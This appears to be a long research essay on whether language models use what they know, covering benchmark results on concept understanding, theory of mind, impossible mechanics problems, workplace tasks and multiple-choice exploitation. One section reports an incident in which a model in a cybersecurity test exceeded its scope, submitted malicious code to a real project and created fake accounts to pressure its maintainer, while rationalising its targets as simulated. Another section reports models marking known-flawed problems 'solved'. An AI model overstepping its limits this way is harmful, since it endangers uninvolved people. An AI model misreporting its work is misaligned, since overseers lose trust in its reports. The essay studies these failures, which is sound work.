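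The formal version treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant string, such as a poem or a proposed definition, as valid or invalid. The correct function is *f*\*. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any interpretation a human might hold that agrees with *f*\* on all of them agrees with it everywhere. A person who answers every keystone question correctly has therefore understood the concept. The same inference holds for a model only if models cannot misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do. If a model answers every keystone question correctly and then misuses the concept, that condition has failed, and the keystone is not a valid test of the model's understanding.

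The experiment uses a correct definition as its keystone, and the post on LessWrong criticises that choice. Students memorise definitions and stock problems and pass exams without understanding much, and other people can give good examples of a concept they could not define. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people. A model that defines a sonnet and then miscounts its rhymes might resemble a student who has crammed, and the claim that no human would answer this way would then be false. The practical warning would still hold, and it would apply to people as well.

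The post's author also complains that nobody gave the same tasks to people, and guesses that people who can define a concept would misuse it less than 20 to 30% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues address difficulty with examples instead of scores. In one, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly answered that it did not rhyme. That mistake is hard to attribute to a difficult question. Other items are less clear-cut. The examples for psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct labels were the opinions of behavioural scientists hired online.

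The definitions also leave no room for occasional mistakes. An interpretation assigns one fixed label to each string, and understanding requires every label to be right. People who know what a haiku is still miscount syllables occasionally. Under the strict definition, they have misunderstood haikus, and no short list of questions could be a keystone for them. The framework needs a way to set aside such slips, which psychologists usually attribute to performance rather than competence. If it allows them for people, it must also specify how many a model may make.

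Mancoridis and colleagues tested larger keystones, which required a correct definition plus several correct classifications. They then checked whether the model got ten further classifications right, and found that the larger keystones improved the results only modestly. Requiring all ten to be right is a strict standard, which partly explains the small improvement. A model that gets each question right 95% of the time, independently, gets all ten right in 60% of attempts. A model that gets each right 72% of the time, about the average here, does so in 4%.

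They also tested whether the models had a stable but wrong idea of each concept or no stable idea at all. They had each model write an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate prompt which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in about 1.5%. The paper reports twice these figures, again so that guessing scores 1. GPT-4o's errors therefore cannot all come from one consistent misconception, though o3-mini's might.

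In an automatic version of the test, meant to give a lower bound on the potemkin rate, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. On average, the models graded 31% of the answers incorrectly, counting both answers they had meant to be right and answers they had made slightly wrong on purpose. In the paper's example, a Claude model correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then correctly worked out that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, but marked that answer wrong when grading it. Each answer was graded only once, so some of the 31% may be run-to-run noise.

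### Knowing what somebody knows

A question can also require a concept without mentioning it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Each of its 1,147 two-sentence stories is followed by three questions. In one story, a can of Pringles in a supermarket contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can and walks to the cashier.

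1. Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. Judgement: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Only the first question asks what Mary knows, but the other two depend on it. She cannot see into the can, so she will pay, and paying is reasonable. Language models wrote 3,600 such stories across ten kinds of situation, including second-hand sales, healthcare and locked phones. The researchers kept only the stories that three human annotators all judged valid. Each question has two answers to choose from, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

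| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

These models are now old. The newest is GPT-5, which Gu and colleagues added in a later version of the paper, and it did worse on behaviour and judgement than two earlier models. More computation did not reliably help either. For example, raising o1's reasoning effort moved its behaviour score from 58.8% to 60.2%.

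Because all three questions concern the same story, the averages limit how often GPT-5 could have answered one correctly and another incorrectly. It must have answered the mental-state question correctly but mispredicted the behaviour in at least 34.1% of stories (98.5 − 64.4). It got the mental-state question wrong in only 1.5% of stories, so the reverse could have happened in at most 1.5%. The stories where it predicted behaviour correctly therefore fall nearly all within those where it answered the mental-state question correctly, and its transfer rate from mental state to behaviour is at most 65%.

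Guessing on a two-way question would score about 50%, so scores as low as 15% need another explanation. The models may have answered as though the character knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily's toolbox contains a venomous snake, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Even when told to reason step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its written reasoning described the danger in the box and then what a neighbour "knowing or suspecting" it would do, but did not address whether the neighbour knew.

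The design of the test may explain part of the judgement gap. Every story has an unaware character, so the correct answer to the first question is always no, and the correct answer to the third is always that the action was reasonable. A model biased towards negative answers would do well on the first question and badly on the third, whatever it understood. This bias cannot explain the behaviour scores, because the behaviour question offers a choice between two actions rather than yes or no.

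Gu and colleagues got better evidence of what goes wrong by putting the mental-state question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt before asking about behaviour or judgement. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, about as high as its mental-state score, and its judgement score rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. This suggests its earlier mistakes came mostly from not using what it could already say about the character's knowledge. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B also improved on behaviour, to 82.8% and 89.5%, but they still judged only 42.2% and 25.8% of the actions correctly, so failing to think of the character's knowledge explains at most part of their trouble with the judgement questions.

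General advice worked less well than the specific reminder. A system prompt telling the models to consider everyone's mental state changed their behaviour scores by −2 to +6 points. An instruction to think step by step raised GPT-4o's score from 49.5% to 62.8% but barely changed Llama's.

### Problems that cannot have an answer

Every SimpleToM question has a right answer among its options, but some of the mechanics problems in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* have no solution, and the prompt contains no warning of this. The study gave 14 models 30 pairs of problems. In each pair, one problem is valid, and the other changes one given value or assumption so that the situation is physically impossible. The valid problems supplied some of the noise estimates above. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to one part in a million. Every reply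 had to end with a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve". A model counts as rejecting a problem if it chooses "cannot solve" or withholds a required answer.

The twins are technically two items because they have different correct responses, but the calculation that solves the valid version also reveals the flaw in the other. The pair therefore tests whether a model draws a conclusion that its own working supports.

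In one pair, a beam 7.8 metres long lies on a bed that can push up on it but cannot pull it down. A light load presses down near the middle, and a load four times as heavy presses down towards the right end. The heavy load pushes the right side into the bed, so the leftmost 2.15 metres lose contact and the left end rises by 3.49 mm. The valid version includes a dial gauge reading of 3.49 mm up at the left end, which agrees with the mechanics, while the flawed version gives the reading as 2.84 mm down, which the loads and the bed make impossible. The questions that follow are the same in both versions and include the length in contact and the uplift.

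Four models each handled the flawed version differently. GPT-6-Astra calculated the uplift, pointed out that it contradicted the gauge reading, and chose "cannot solve". Fable 5.1 pointed out the same contradiction but disregarded the reading, gave the numbers for a beam with a lifted end, and chose "solved". Sonnet 5 considered whether the end had lifted, but took the reading as confirmation that it had stayed down. Haiku 4.5 simply used the reading as the position of the beam's end and based its answer on it.

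Models that were better at solving valid problems did not always reject more flawed ones. Each model also attempted 25 separate valid problems of the same types. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of these and rejected 7 of the 30 flawed twins, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28. Across all 14 models, those that solved more tended to reject more, with a rank correlation of 0.70, which still allows large exceptions. Opus 4.8 solved 25 of the 30 valid versions in the pairs themselves, so in at least 18 pairs it solved the valid problem but failed to reject the impossible one.

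In a retest about a day later, Opus 4.8 solved 24 valid versions but rejected the flawed twins of only 8 of them, so for this model, solving a problem is clearly far from sufficient for rejecting its flawed twin. The model rejected 9 flawed versions in total, and if solving and rejecting were unrelated, about 7 pairs would have shown both. With only six unsolved valid versions, the sample is too small to establish whether solving a problem makes the model more likely to reject the twin.

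A model could also reject many problems because it gives up easily. The smaller open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems but also 14 valid ones, each time on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models rarely rejected a valid problem, and they identified the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections of flawed problems.

### When the reply states the flaw and the status does not

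The more recent models failed mainly in how they reported the problem. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems, although all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of these replies, the model then answered a corrected version of the problem and still reported "solved". The numbers in the other reply fitted no possible state of the beam. AI raters judged whether each reply stated the flaw without knowing which model had written it, and separate calculations checked which version of the problem the reply's numbers matched.

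An engineer who read such a reply in full would learn about the bad gauge reading and get a usable answer, but a program that read only the status would treat the problem as solved. Six of the 11 corrections appeared in a structured field for reasons, and the other five appeared only in the surrounding prose. Eight of the 12 misses involved the beam and gauge, where an engineer would naturally ignore a faulty instrument, so the pattern may be less common with other kinds of flaw.

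Which problems count as solved depends heavily on the scoring rule. When scored by status, these three models handled 78 of the 90 flawed problems correctly. Accepting any clear statement of the flaw would raise that to at least 86. Opus 4.8 would still do badly under this looser rule, because it stated the flaw in only 8 of its 23 misses. In 5 of those 8, it then gave numbers for the impossible situation. Sonnet 5 made a relevant check on 14 of the 30 flawed problems but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

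Changing the reply form had a large effect. The retest ran four Anthropic models twice, once with the original form and once with a form that replaced the "cannot solve" option with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Neither prompt told the models to check the problem. Sonnet 5 reached a usage limit, which left 16 pairs for comparison.

| Model | Pairs | Flawed versions rejected | Valid versions solved | Both in the same pair |
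|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Opus 5 had stated the flaw in all of its earlier misses, so the new form may only have given it a suitable place to report what it had already noticed. This does not explain the result for Opus 4.8, which had not mentioned the flaw in most of its misses but now rejected every flawed problem. The word "flawed" on the form probably prompted it to look for flaws. The reminder in SimpleToM is similar, but the form raises only the possibility of a flaw, and the model still has to find it.

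An earlier comparison on nine of the pairs supports the same conclusion. Five Anthropic models rejected 43 of 45 flawed problems when the prompt told them to check the statement but kept the original status options, and the same number when only the form changed. Either change alone brought rejection close to its maximum.

Three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the new form. New false alarms account for at most two of the five problems that Opus 4.8 lost and at most two of the four that Sonnet 5 lost, so these two models must also have got more answers wrong. Drops of four or five problems between single runs could be partly noise. The rise in rejections is much too large to be noise in three of the models, though the baseline was unstable. With the original form, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs but only 12 in the retest, on the same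 prompts and under the same model name. Either the model behind that name had changed or its results vary far more than the three earlier runs suggested.

### Work tasks with an unnamed problem

A model can at least recognise an impossible beam problem as a mechanics problem. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a test from the company Clio AI, also removes that help. Its 223 work assignments cover areas such as acquisitions, contracts, pharmacy and management. The model gets the documents and a request for a piece of work, and must identify the real difficulty itself. Most of the tasks come from real incidents, and the difficulty often lies in someone's hidden motives.

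In one task, a company has offered a job candidate $180,000 and can go up to $195,000. The candidate says she has a rival offer of $210,000 and asks the company to match it. The file shows that such roles pay at most $205,000, that her application has taken five weeks although real competition usually shortens the process to two or three, and that she asked in interviews about meetings and working hours, not money. A typical model believes the claim and proposes $195,000. The model is supposed to treat the claim as a possible bluff and find out what she wants before making a counter-offer.

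Each task has about five mandatory criteria, and a reply that fails any of them scores zero. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges each criterion separately. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 16 models, passing 27.9% of its tasks in the best of three runs. The top eight models averaged 17.8%. Where Opus 4.6 failed, its replies still met about 60% of the optional criteria for thoroughness, so they tended to look competent but miss something Maloo considers essential.

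Maloo interprets this as a gap between knowledge and its use, and writes that the same models explain the relevant concept correctly when asked directly. That claim is plausible, since these models can explain what a bluff is, but Maloo reports no scores for direct questions on the same items, so a transfer rate cannot be calculated. Maloo also acknowledges not having run the tasks with explicit hints about the strategic problem. A model that failed the salary task may have missed the possibility of a bluff, or may have considered it and then negotiated badly. Hints like those Gu and colleagues used would help separate these cases.

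The 27.9% score is also hard to interpret as a rate of recognition, because a reply must meet every criterion to pass. In the salary task, it must advise against jumping to $195,000, name at least two signs of a bluff, show willingness to let the candidate go, insist on asking about her priorities first, and judge her alternatives to be weaker than she suggests. A reply that spotted the bluff but did not show willingness to let her go would score zero, the same as one that noticed nothing. A model that met each of five criteria 77.5% of the time, independently, would pass 28% of tasks, so the best model's score is compatible with a fairly high success rate on each criterion.

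Maloo defends the all-or-nothing rule by arguing that one serious mistake can ruin a piece of professional work, as when a contract review misses the liability clause. The rule is a reasonable standard for whether to rely on the work, but a poor measure of whether the model recognised the problem, which the test is meant to isolate. The criteria also have limited authority because three language models drafted them, Maloo made the final selection, and no human professionals have taken the test for comparison. People who work in the relevant fields did review the scenarios for realism and difficulty.

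Better evidence that recognition matters comes from differences between kinds of task. In categories of ordinary professional work, such as financial analysis and research planning, 50% to 75% of tasks were passed by at least one of the top eight models. In categories that depend on other people's strategies and incentives, the share was 0% to 39%. (Maloo calls these figures pass rates, but they are too high to be averages for models that passed 17.8% of tasks overall. They fit the share of tasks that at least one of the eight passed.) The same strict rule applied to both groups, so strictness alone does not explain the difference. However, the strategic tasks may also be harder even for a model that knows what the problem is.

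Different models passed different tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 47, including 21 that Opus 4.6 failed. If their results were unrelated, models with the same totals would have produced about 34 such tasks. This gives an H of 0.38, roughly half of what Zhou and colleagues typically found between two runs of one model on programming problems. Whole-test scores moved by only one to three points between runs, but Maloo does not report how many individual tasks switched between pass and fail, so we don't know how many of the 21 are due to noise.

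### Saying that an action is harmful and taking it anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has compared a model's direct answers with its conduct as an agent, where it acts over many steps with real tools. The comparison followed an incident in July 2026, when models in AISI's cybersecurity tests took unsanctioned actions against real people uninvolved in the tests (AISI, 2026). The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, and Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No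 harm resulted.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in simulation. They observed the model's actions during the task and separately asked it about the task's scope. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

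Here the model had to judge harm rather than calculate, and when asked directly, it often judged correctly. During the task, given the same facts, it frequently reasoned that its targets were only simulated people, and gave invalid justifications. The direct question may have helped simply by raising the issue of harm, as the reminder did for Mary and the mouldy chips. But in many runs Mythos 5 considered whether its targets were real and still reached the wrong conclusion, so a failure to think of the issue cannot be the whole explanation. The task also gave it a goal, which the direct question did not, and concluding that nobody real was involved removed an obstacle to that goal.

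Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. The replay is also a reason not to rely on interviews, since a model that correctly identifies an attack as harmful when asked may still carry it out.

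## Does showing answer options change which problems a model solves?

Adding a list of options changes a question far less than hiding it in a workplace task. The facts stay the same, and the question still makes clear what the model has to find. But the options add information, which can lead the model to an answer it would not have reached without them, or away from one it would have.

### What a list of options adds

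In the print-shop question, a model that calculates 11:25 can redo the calculation because no option matches. It can eliminate 11:00 because the jobs alone take until then, leaving no time for cleaning. It may also respond to cues unrelated to the problem, such as the right answer being worded more carefully than the others.

A model can solve some problems by substituting the answer options back into the question. In one problem from *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), a microeconomics test, the model must work out how much extra capital a wallet maker should invest, given a production formula, several possible prices and a cost that grows with the square of the investment. The intended method is calculus, but GPT-4o calculated the profit for each of the four options and chose the most profitable. The researchers spot-checked correct answers to this type of problem from GPT-4o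 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all of them used this shortcut. The shortcut is sound when the options include the best amount, but a business making this decision in practice would have no list of options to check.

Raman and colleagues also hid the options until the model had finished its reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy on these profit problems fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In a free-answer version, no model exceeded 10% accuracy.

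Options can also correct a misreading. Another question concerns 820 urban shoppers, who each want 5.416 units of bedding, and 384 suburban shoppers, who each want 2.528. With the options hidden, GPT-4o added the two per-shopper figures and got a total demand of 7.944. When it could see the options, which were in the thousands, it multiplied each figure by the number of shoppers and got the right answer, about 5,412. The size of the options probably revealed the mistake. On the same type of problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 38% when the right answer had five digits and 72% when it had six.

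### Know it or guess

Part of any drop in score without options is just the loss of the chance to guess. Suppose a model answers a share *A* of questions correctly without options. If the options only allowed it to guess, it would keep all those successes and choose at random among the *k* options on the rest, for an expected accuracy of

*A* + (1 − *A*)/*k*.

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly without options and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its expected accuracy with options is 60% + 40%/4 = 70%. If it scores 82% with options, the excess is 12 percentage points. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026), by three of the STEER-ME researchers, uses this comparison to measure how much models exploit the options.

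By this measure, the news chatbots described earlier had an excess of 10 to 11 points.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, made the same comparison by adding five plausible wrong answers to each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that originally had no options. All the models they tested scored above the know-it-or-guess figure. This is not very surprising for questions of fact, because a model may recognise a name that it could not produce unaided, as people often do.

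Higher accuracy on reasoning problems when answer options are shown doesn't prove that a model has avoided the reasoning. Suppose a model solves each problem on 60% of its attempts, and its wrong answers never appear among the options. If it uses the options only to check its work, and tries once more when nothing matches, its accuracy rises to 84% before any guessing.

### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

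*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* tests 27 models on 15 sets of questions. In some versions, the models see the options before they reason. In others, they reason about the question alone, then either give a free-form answer or see the options and choose one. Other versions leave out the question or replace the right answer with "none of the above".

On questions that can be answered without options, models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options first. Nearly every model scored higher than it would have by answering the questions it knew and guessing on the rest, and reasoning models generally exceeded that prediction by the most. OpenAI's o3 had less room to exceed it. The model scored 77.3% without options, and guessing among four options on the remaining questions would have raised that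 to 83%, so it could beat the prediction by at most 17 points.

Whether models saw the options before or after reasoning made a large difference. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-answer scores when models reasoned about the question alone and then chose a letter. They became less reliable mainly when models could reason with the options in view. It is hard to limit reasoning models to reasoning without the options in view, because they start reasoning again once the options appear. The Qwen3 models have a setting that prevents this, and using it, the study showed that they gained more from reasoning about the question and options together than any of the non-reasoning models did.

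A model that calculates the wrong answer can still get a question right by picking the nearest option. For example, it might calculate 5,300, find 5,412 on the list and pick it. This explained about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with options, but more than 80% for the small Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters.

### Answers without a question

If a model sees only the options and still beats guessing, the options must contain clues. In *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, Qwen3-32B did this best, scoring 13 points above chance. Such clues are a real flaw in the tests, but they explain only part of a large excess. If the model in the worked example guessed this well on the 40% of questions it could not answer, it would score about 75%, which is 5 points more than with blind guessing but still well short of 82%. The rest would have to come from using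 the options together with the question.

The clues are stronger in some medical tests. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, gave three strong models only the four options from medical exam questions, and the models typically chose correctly 40 to 50% of the time. One of the questions in the collection has these options:

- influx of sodium ions
- influx of calcium ions from the cell's internal store
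- efflux of calcium ions
- influx of calcium ions from outside the cell

The third option is correct. A test-taker could choose it because it is the only option that describes an efflux. Someone who knows how muscle works might instead guess, correctly, that the question is about what makes a muscle cell relax, and answer that question.

The second strategy uses medical knowledge, and *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2026) argues that models sometimes do something similar. It finds that a model that answers correctly without seeing the question is not necessarily using a shallow shortcut, because it may have inferred the question from the options. The model's score would still overstate how well it answers questions when no options are given.

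Writing harder wrong answers does not reliably stop models from inferring the right answer from the options alone. MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with up to ten options, was meant to be harder than the four-option MMLU. Its options generally revealed less to models, but most models still scored above chance without seeing the question, and reasoning models did so by a wider margin than the others.

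### None of the above

When "none of the above" replaces the right answer, a model can no longer confirm a calculation by finding the result on the list, or spot the right answer by its wording. In *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, reasoning models worked on each question before seeing the options, which sometimes lacked the right answer. They scored 2 to 15 points lower than when they saw a full set of options from the start.

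This control is complicated by differences in how readily models choose "none of the above". When they saw only the options, reasoning models chose it 56% of the time and other models 30%, although it was correct in 25% of cases. In their written reasoning, they often treated the item as a trick question. In STEER-ME, Claude 3 Haiku identified only 5% of the cases where no other option was right. GPT-4o mini identified 75%, but fewer than half of its "none" answers were correct. A lower score on such items may reflect reluctance to reject every other option as well as dependence on the right answer being listed.

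In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with no valid answer. Models trained to follow instructions often chose an invalid option anyway. Liu and colleagues found that when they replaced the right answer, a model might correctly reject every wrong option in its reasoning and then choose one of them in the same reply, so its final choice didn't reflect its correct reasoning. Mismatches between the reasoning and the final choice rose from 18% on ordinary questions to 50% on the altered ones.

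### An excess of zero can hide different solved sets

The excess is a net figure. Let *r* be the share of free-answer successes that a model keeps when it sees options, and *g* the share of free-answer failures that it turns into successes. Its accuracy with options is *Ar* + (1 − *A*)*g*, so

excess = (1 − *A*)(*g* − 1/*k*) − *A*(1 − *r*).

The first term is what the model gains from the options beyond guessing. The second is what it loses because of them.

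For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without options. With four options, it keeps 45 of those and gets 25 of the other 40, for a total of 70. This matches the know-it-or-guess prediction, so the excess is zero. But the model failed 15 questions with options that it had answered correctly without them, and it got 15 more of the other 40 than guessing would give. Totals of 60 and 70 are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 30 such losses. In the earlier example, where the excess was 12 points, there could still be as many as 18.

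A positive excess is therefore evidence that options help on some items, but we can't tell from it whether they hurt on others. To find out, we have to look at items the model solves only without options, or at models whose average score falls when options appear.

### When options get in the way

Cocchieri and colleagues rewrote about 3,150 medical exam questions so that they made sense without answer options, then gave both versions to 11 models. The large models usually did better with options. GPT-5-mini scored about 90% with them and 86% without. But several small models did better without options, scoring roughly 70 to 72%, compared with 63 to 65% with them. For these models, at least 5% of the items are therefore nesting violations, which the model solved without options but missed with them.

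The likely reason is that plausible wrong answers distract a weaker model. A small model may give the usual drug for a condition when it sees no options, but choose another when three similar drugs are listed beside it. Scoring errors could also contribute. One model judge mapped each free answer to the closest option, and a second checked the answers that fitted none. On samples, humans agreed with the first judge 95.5% of the time and found about 81% of the second judge's decisions fully correct. The second judge handled at most a tenth of the answers, so together they could misjudge about 6% of items. These errors could explain the whole gap only if nearly all of them favoured the free answers, and the researchers found no bias in the mapping towards any particular option.

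A model can also lose a correct answer by choosing the wrong letter for it. In one setup in *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, models reasoned to a free-text answer, then saw the options and had to name a letter at once. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B was right in free text but then chose the wrong letter only 1.9% of the time, compared with 27.4% for Mixtral 8x7B and 67.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. Rates as high as the last two suggest trouble with the reply format more than a change of mind about the answer. To avoid penalising models for this step, the study counted a question as solved if either the free-text answer or the letter was right. That is sensible for measuring exploitation, but it hides the questions on which multiple choice made a correct answer look wrong.

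The wrong option a model chooses can also mislead anyone studying its mistakes. GPT-4o calculated a total bedding demand of 7.944, but every option was in the thousands, and it chose 1,832.01. A tester who had included 1,832.01 to detect a particular error would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o had made that error. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* finds that the wrong options models choose often give a misleading picture of what went wrong.

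Sometimes choosing a letter is the main obstacle. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) scored 22 models on the same questions in two ways. In the first, the model saw lettered options, and the most probable letter counted as its answer. In the second, it saw no list, and its answer was the option with the highest length-adjusted probability as a continuation of the question.

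| Test | Choosing a letter | Scoring each continuation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| WinoGrande (filling a gap in a sentence) | 58.1% | 65.6% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a short scene) | 34.4% | 70.8% |

On HellaSwag, the average model failed to choose the right letter on at least 36% of the items where it had given the right ending the highest probability. In the researchers' example, a man puts bread in a toaster and pushes down the lever, and a model has to say what he does next. Language models are first trained to predict how a text continues, so it makes sense that the continuation format suits this task. Listing the options works better for science questions that begin "Which of the following", since they make little sense without the list. Including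 up to ten worked examples in the prompt narrowed the differences between formats but often did not remove them.

Both versions have the model choose among fixed candidates, so neither is a free-answer question. The comparison still matters for nesting because it shows that the probabilities a model assigns to the answers can reflect knowledge of an item that its choice of letter does not.

### Scoring errors that look like format effects

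Free answers need more interpretation than letters, but the chosen letter can also be hard to identify in a long reply. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared methods of extracting the chosen option and found that the choice of method can change how models compare. A simple pattern search can miss an answer in an unexpected place. A language model used as an extractor is more flexible, but it may miss that a reply contradicts itself, or it may solve the question and report its own answer instead of the one in the reply.

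Scoring errors on the multiple-choice side directly produce false violations. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly in both formats and the extractor misses the letter in 3% of replies, then 1.8% of all questions will seem solved without options and failed with them. Rerunning the test may not reveal the mistake, just as it may not reveal a wrong answer key.

When a model answers freely, a judge has to decide whether "twenty past eleven" means 11:20. Chandak and colleagues (2025) argue for *answer matching*, in which a language model compares the free answer with a reference answer. This judge does not need to solve the problem and never sees the wrong options. In the medical study, by contrast, the first judge saw the whole list, so it could mark a vague answer correct because the right option was the closest match. STEER-ME also relies partly on the list, accepting a number if it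 is within 2% of the right answer and no wrong option is closer.

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the need for judgement in marking with ReVeL, a method that rewrites questions to specify the form of the answer. For example, a question about a refrigerator's efficiency and power use asks for two numbers in a set order, with the power in kilowatts. Simple rules could then mark 70 to 96% of the questions, depending on the test. On 600 sampled replies, combining these rules with a model judge gave the correct mark 98.5% of the time and wrongly accepted 0.3% of incorrect answers. A model judge alone was correct 97.3% of the time and wrongly accepted 2.0%.

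Rewriting questions can also change how much options appear to help. When the options were simply removed from suitable MMLU-Pro questions, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 53.4% to 27.6%. Its score with options was nearly 19 points higher than expected if it either knew the answer or guessed at random among ten options. After ReVeL rewriting, the model scored 49.1% with options and 39.0% without, and the excess was only 4 points.

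The two comparisons use different questions, which may explain part of this. Only about half of the MMLU-Pro questions still make sense without their options. ReVeL keeps many of the others by asking the model to judge each option true or false, so the model still sees the options. But some of the original 19 points may have come from free-answer questions that didn't specify what kind of answer to give.

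Training results are further evidence that answering multiple-choice questions is partly a separate skill. After training with rewards for correct multiple-choice answers, the same model improved from 51.6% to 56.4% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, but fell from 21.4% to 17.1% on the versions without options. When it was trained on rewritten questions instead, its average across four tests rose by about 3 points with options and 5 or 6 without.

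The largest recent gaps appear in *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026), an art history test built from school exercises and exams. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on multiple choice but 23.9% on filling in blanks without a word list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on multiple choice but 6.2% on finding the wrong words in a text. Spinaci and colleagues conclude that having knowledge and being able to use it are distinct capabilities.

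Their data cannot show this for individual items because each format has its own questions. More than half of the single-answer multiple-choice questions are in English, while all questions in the other formats are in Italian. Scoring also differs, since one format gives credit for each blank and another for the whole answer.

The twelve models answered an average of 57% of the open-blank questions correctly, but Opus 4.6, which ranked fourth overall, answered only 23.9%. The way it filled in the required answer form is a more likely explanation than it knowing so much less about Renaissance painting than weaker models do. When the researchers also asked for a short justification, one model's score on blanks with a word list rose by 41 points and another's fell by 35, and a request to explain an answer wouldn't change a model's knowledge of art history that much.

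## Can a model that solves a problem also check, refute or write one?

A model given a question has to answer it, with or without options. Checking a colleague's answer of 11:30, or writing a scheduling problem whose answer is 11:20, is a different job. A model can check an answer by solving the problem again. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes the reverse, in which a model that can check answers could find one by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the two jobs differ in how much search they require. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) sums up a large literature as finding that checking is typically easier than solving.

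### Does a model accept its own answers?

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens. The paper calls the model a generator when it answers and a validator when it judges the answer. *Generator-validator consistency* is the share of cases in which the two agree.

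For a task *x*, let *g*(*x*) be the model's answer and *v* its verdict on that answer, which is 1 for "correct" and −1 for "incorrect". Under the naive definition, the pair is consistent if *v* = 1. A model that approves every answer would then score 100% without checking any of them.

Li and colleagues repair this with a random variable *r*, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability and fixes in advance which verdict would be consistent. For arithmetic, the prompt asks for a correct answer when *r* = 1 and for a deliberately wrong one when *r* = −1. For trivia and some writing tasks, the validator instead chooses between two options, one of them the model's own answer. Here *r* records whether that answer is option A or option B, and *v* records which option the validator picks. In both versions the pair is consistent if

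*v* = *r*.

A validator that always says "correct", or always picks option A, now agrees with *r* only half the time.

GPT-4 averaged 75.8% consistency against that baseline of 50%, GPT-3.5 averaged 79.1%, and the small open model Alpaca-30B averaged 59.9%. GPT-4 was consistent on about 95% of trivia questions and 76% of sums, but only 62% on a puzzle about changing one number in an equation and 52% on writing in the voice of a persona who disagrees with the task. These results are for the models as released in 2023, before the extra training on consistent pairs that the same paper proposes.

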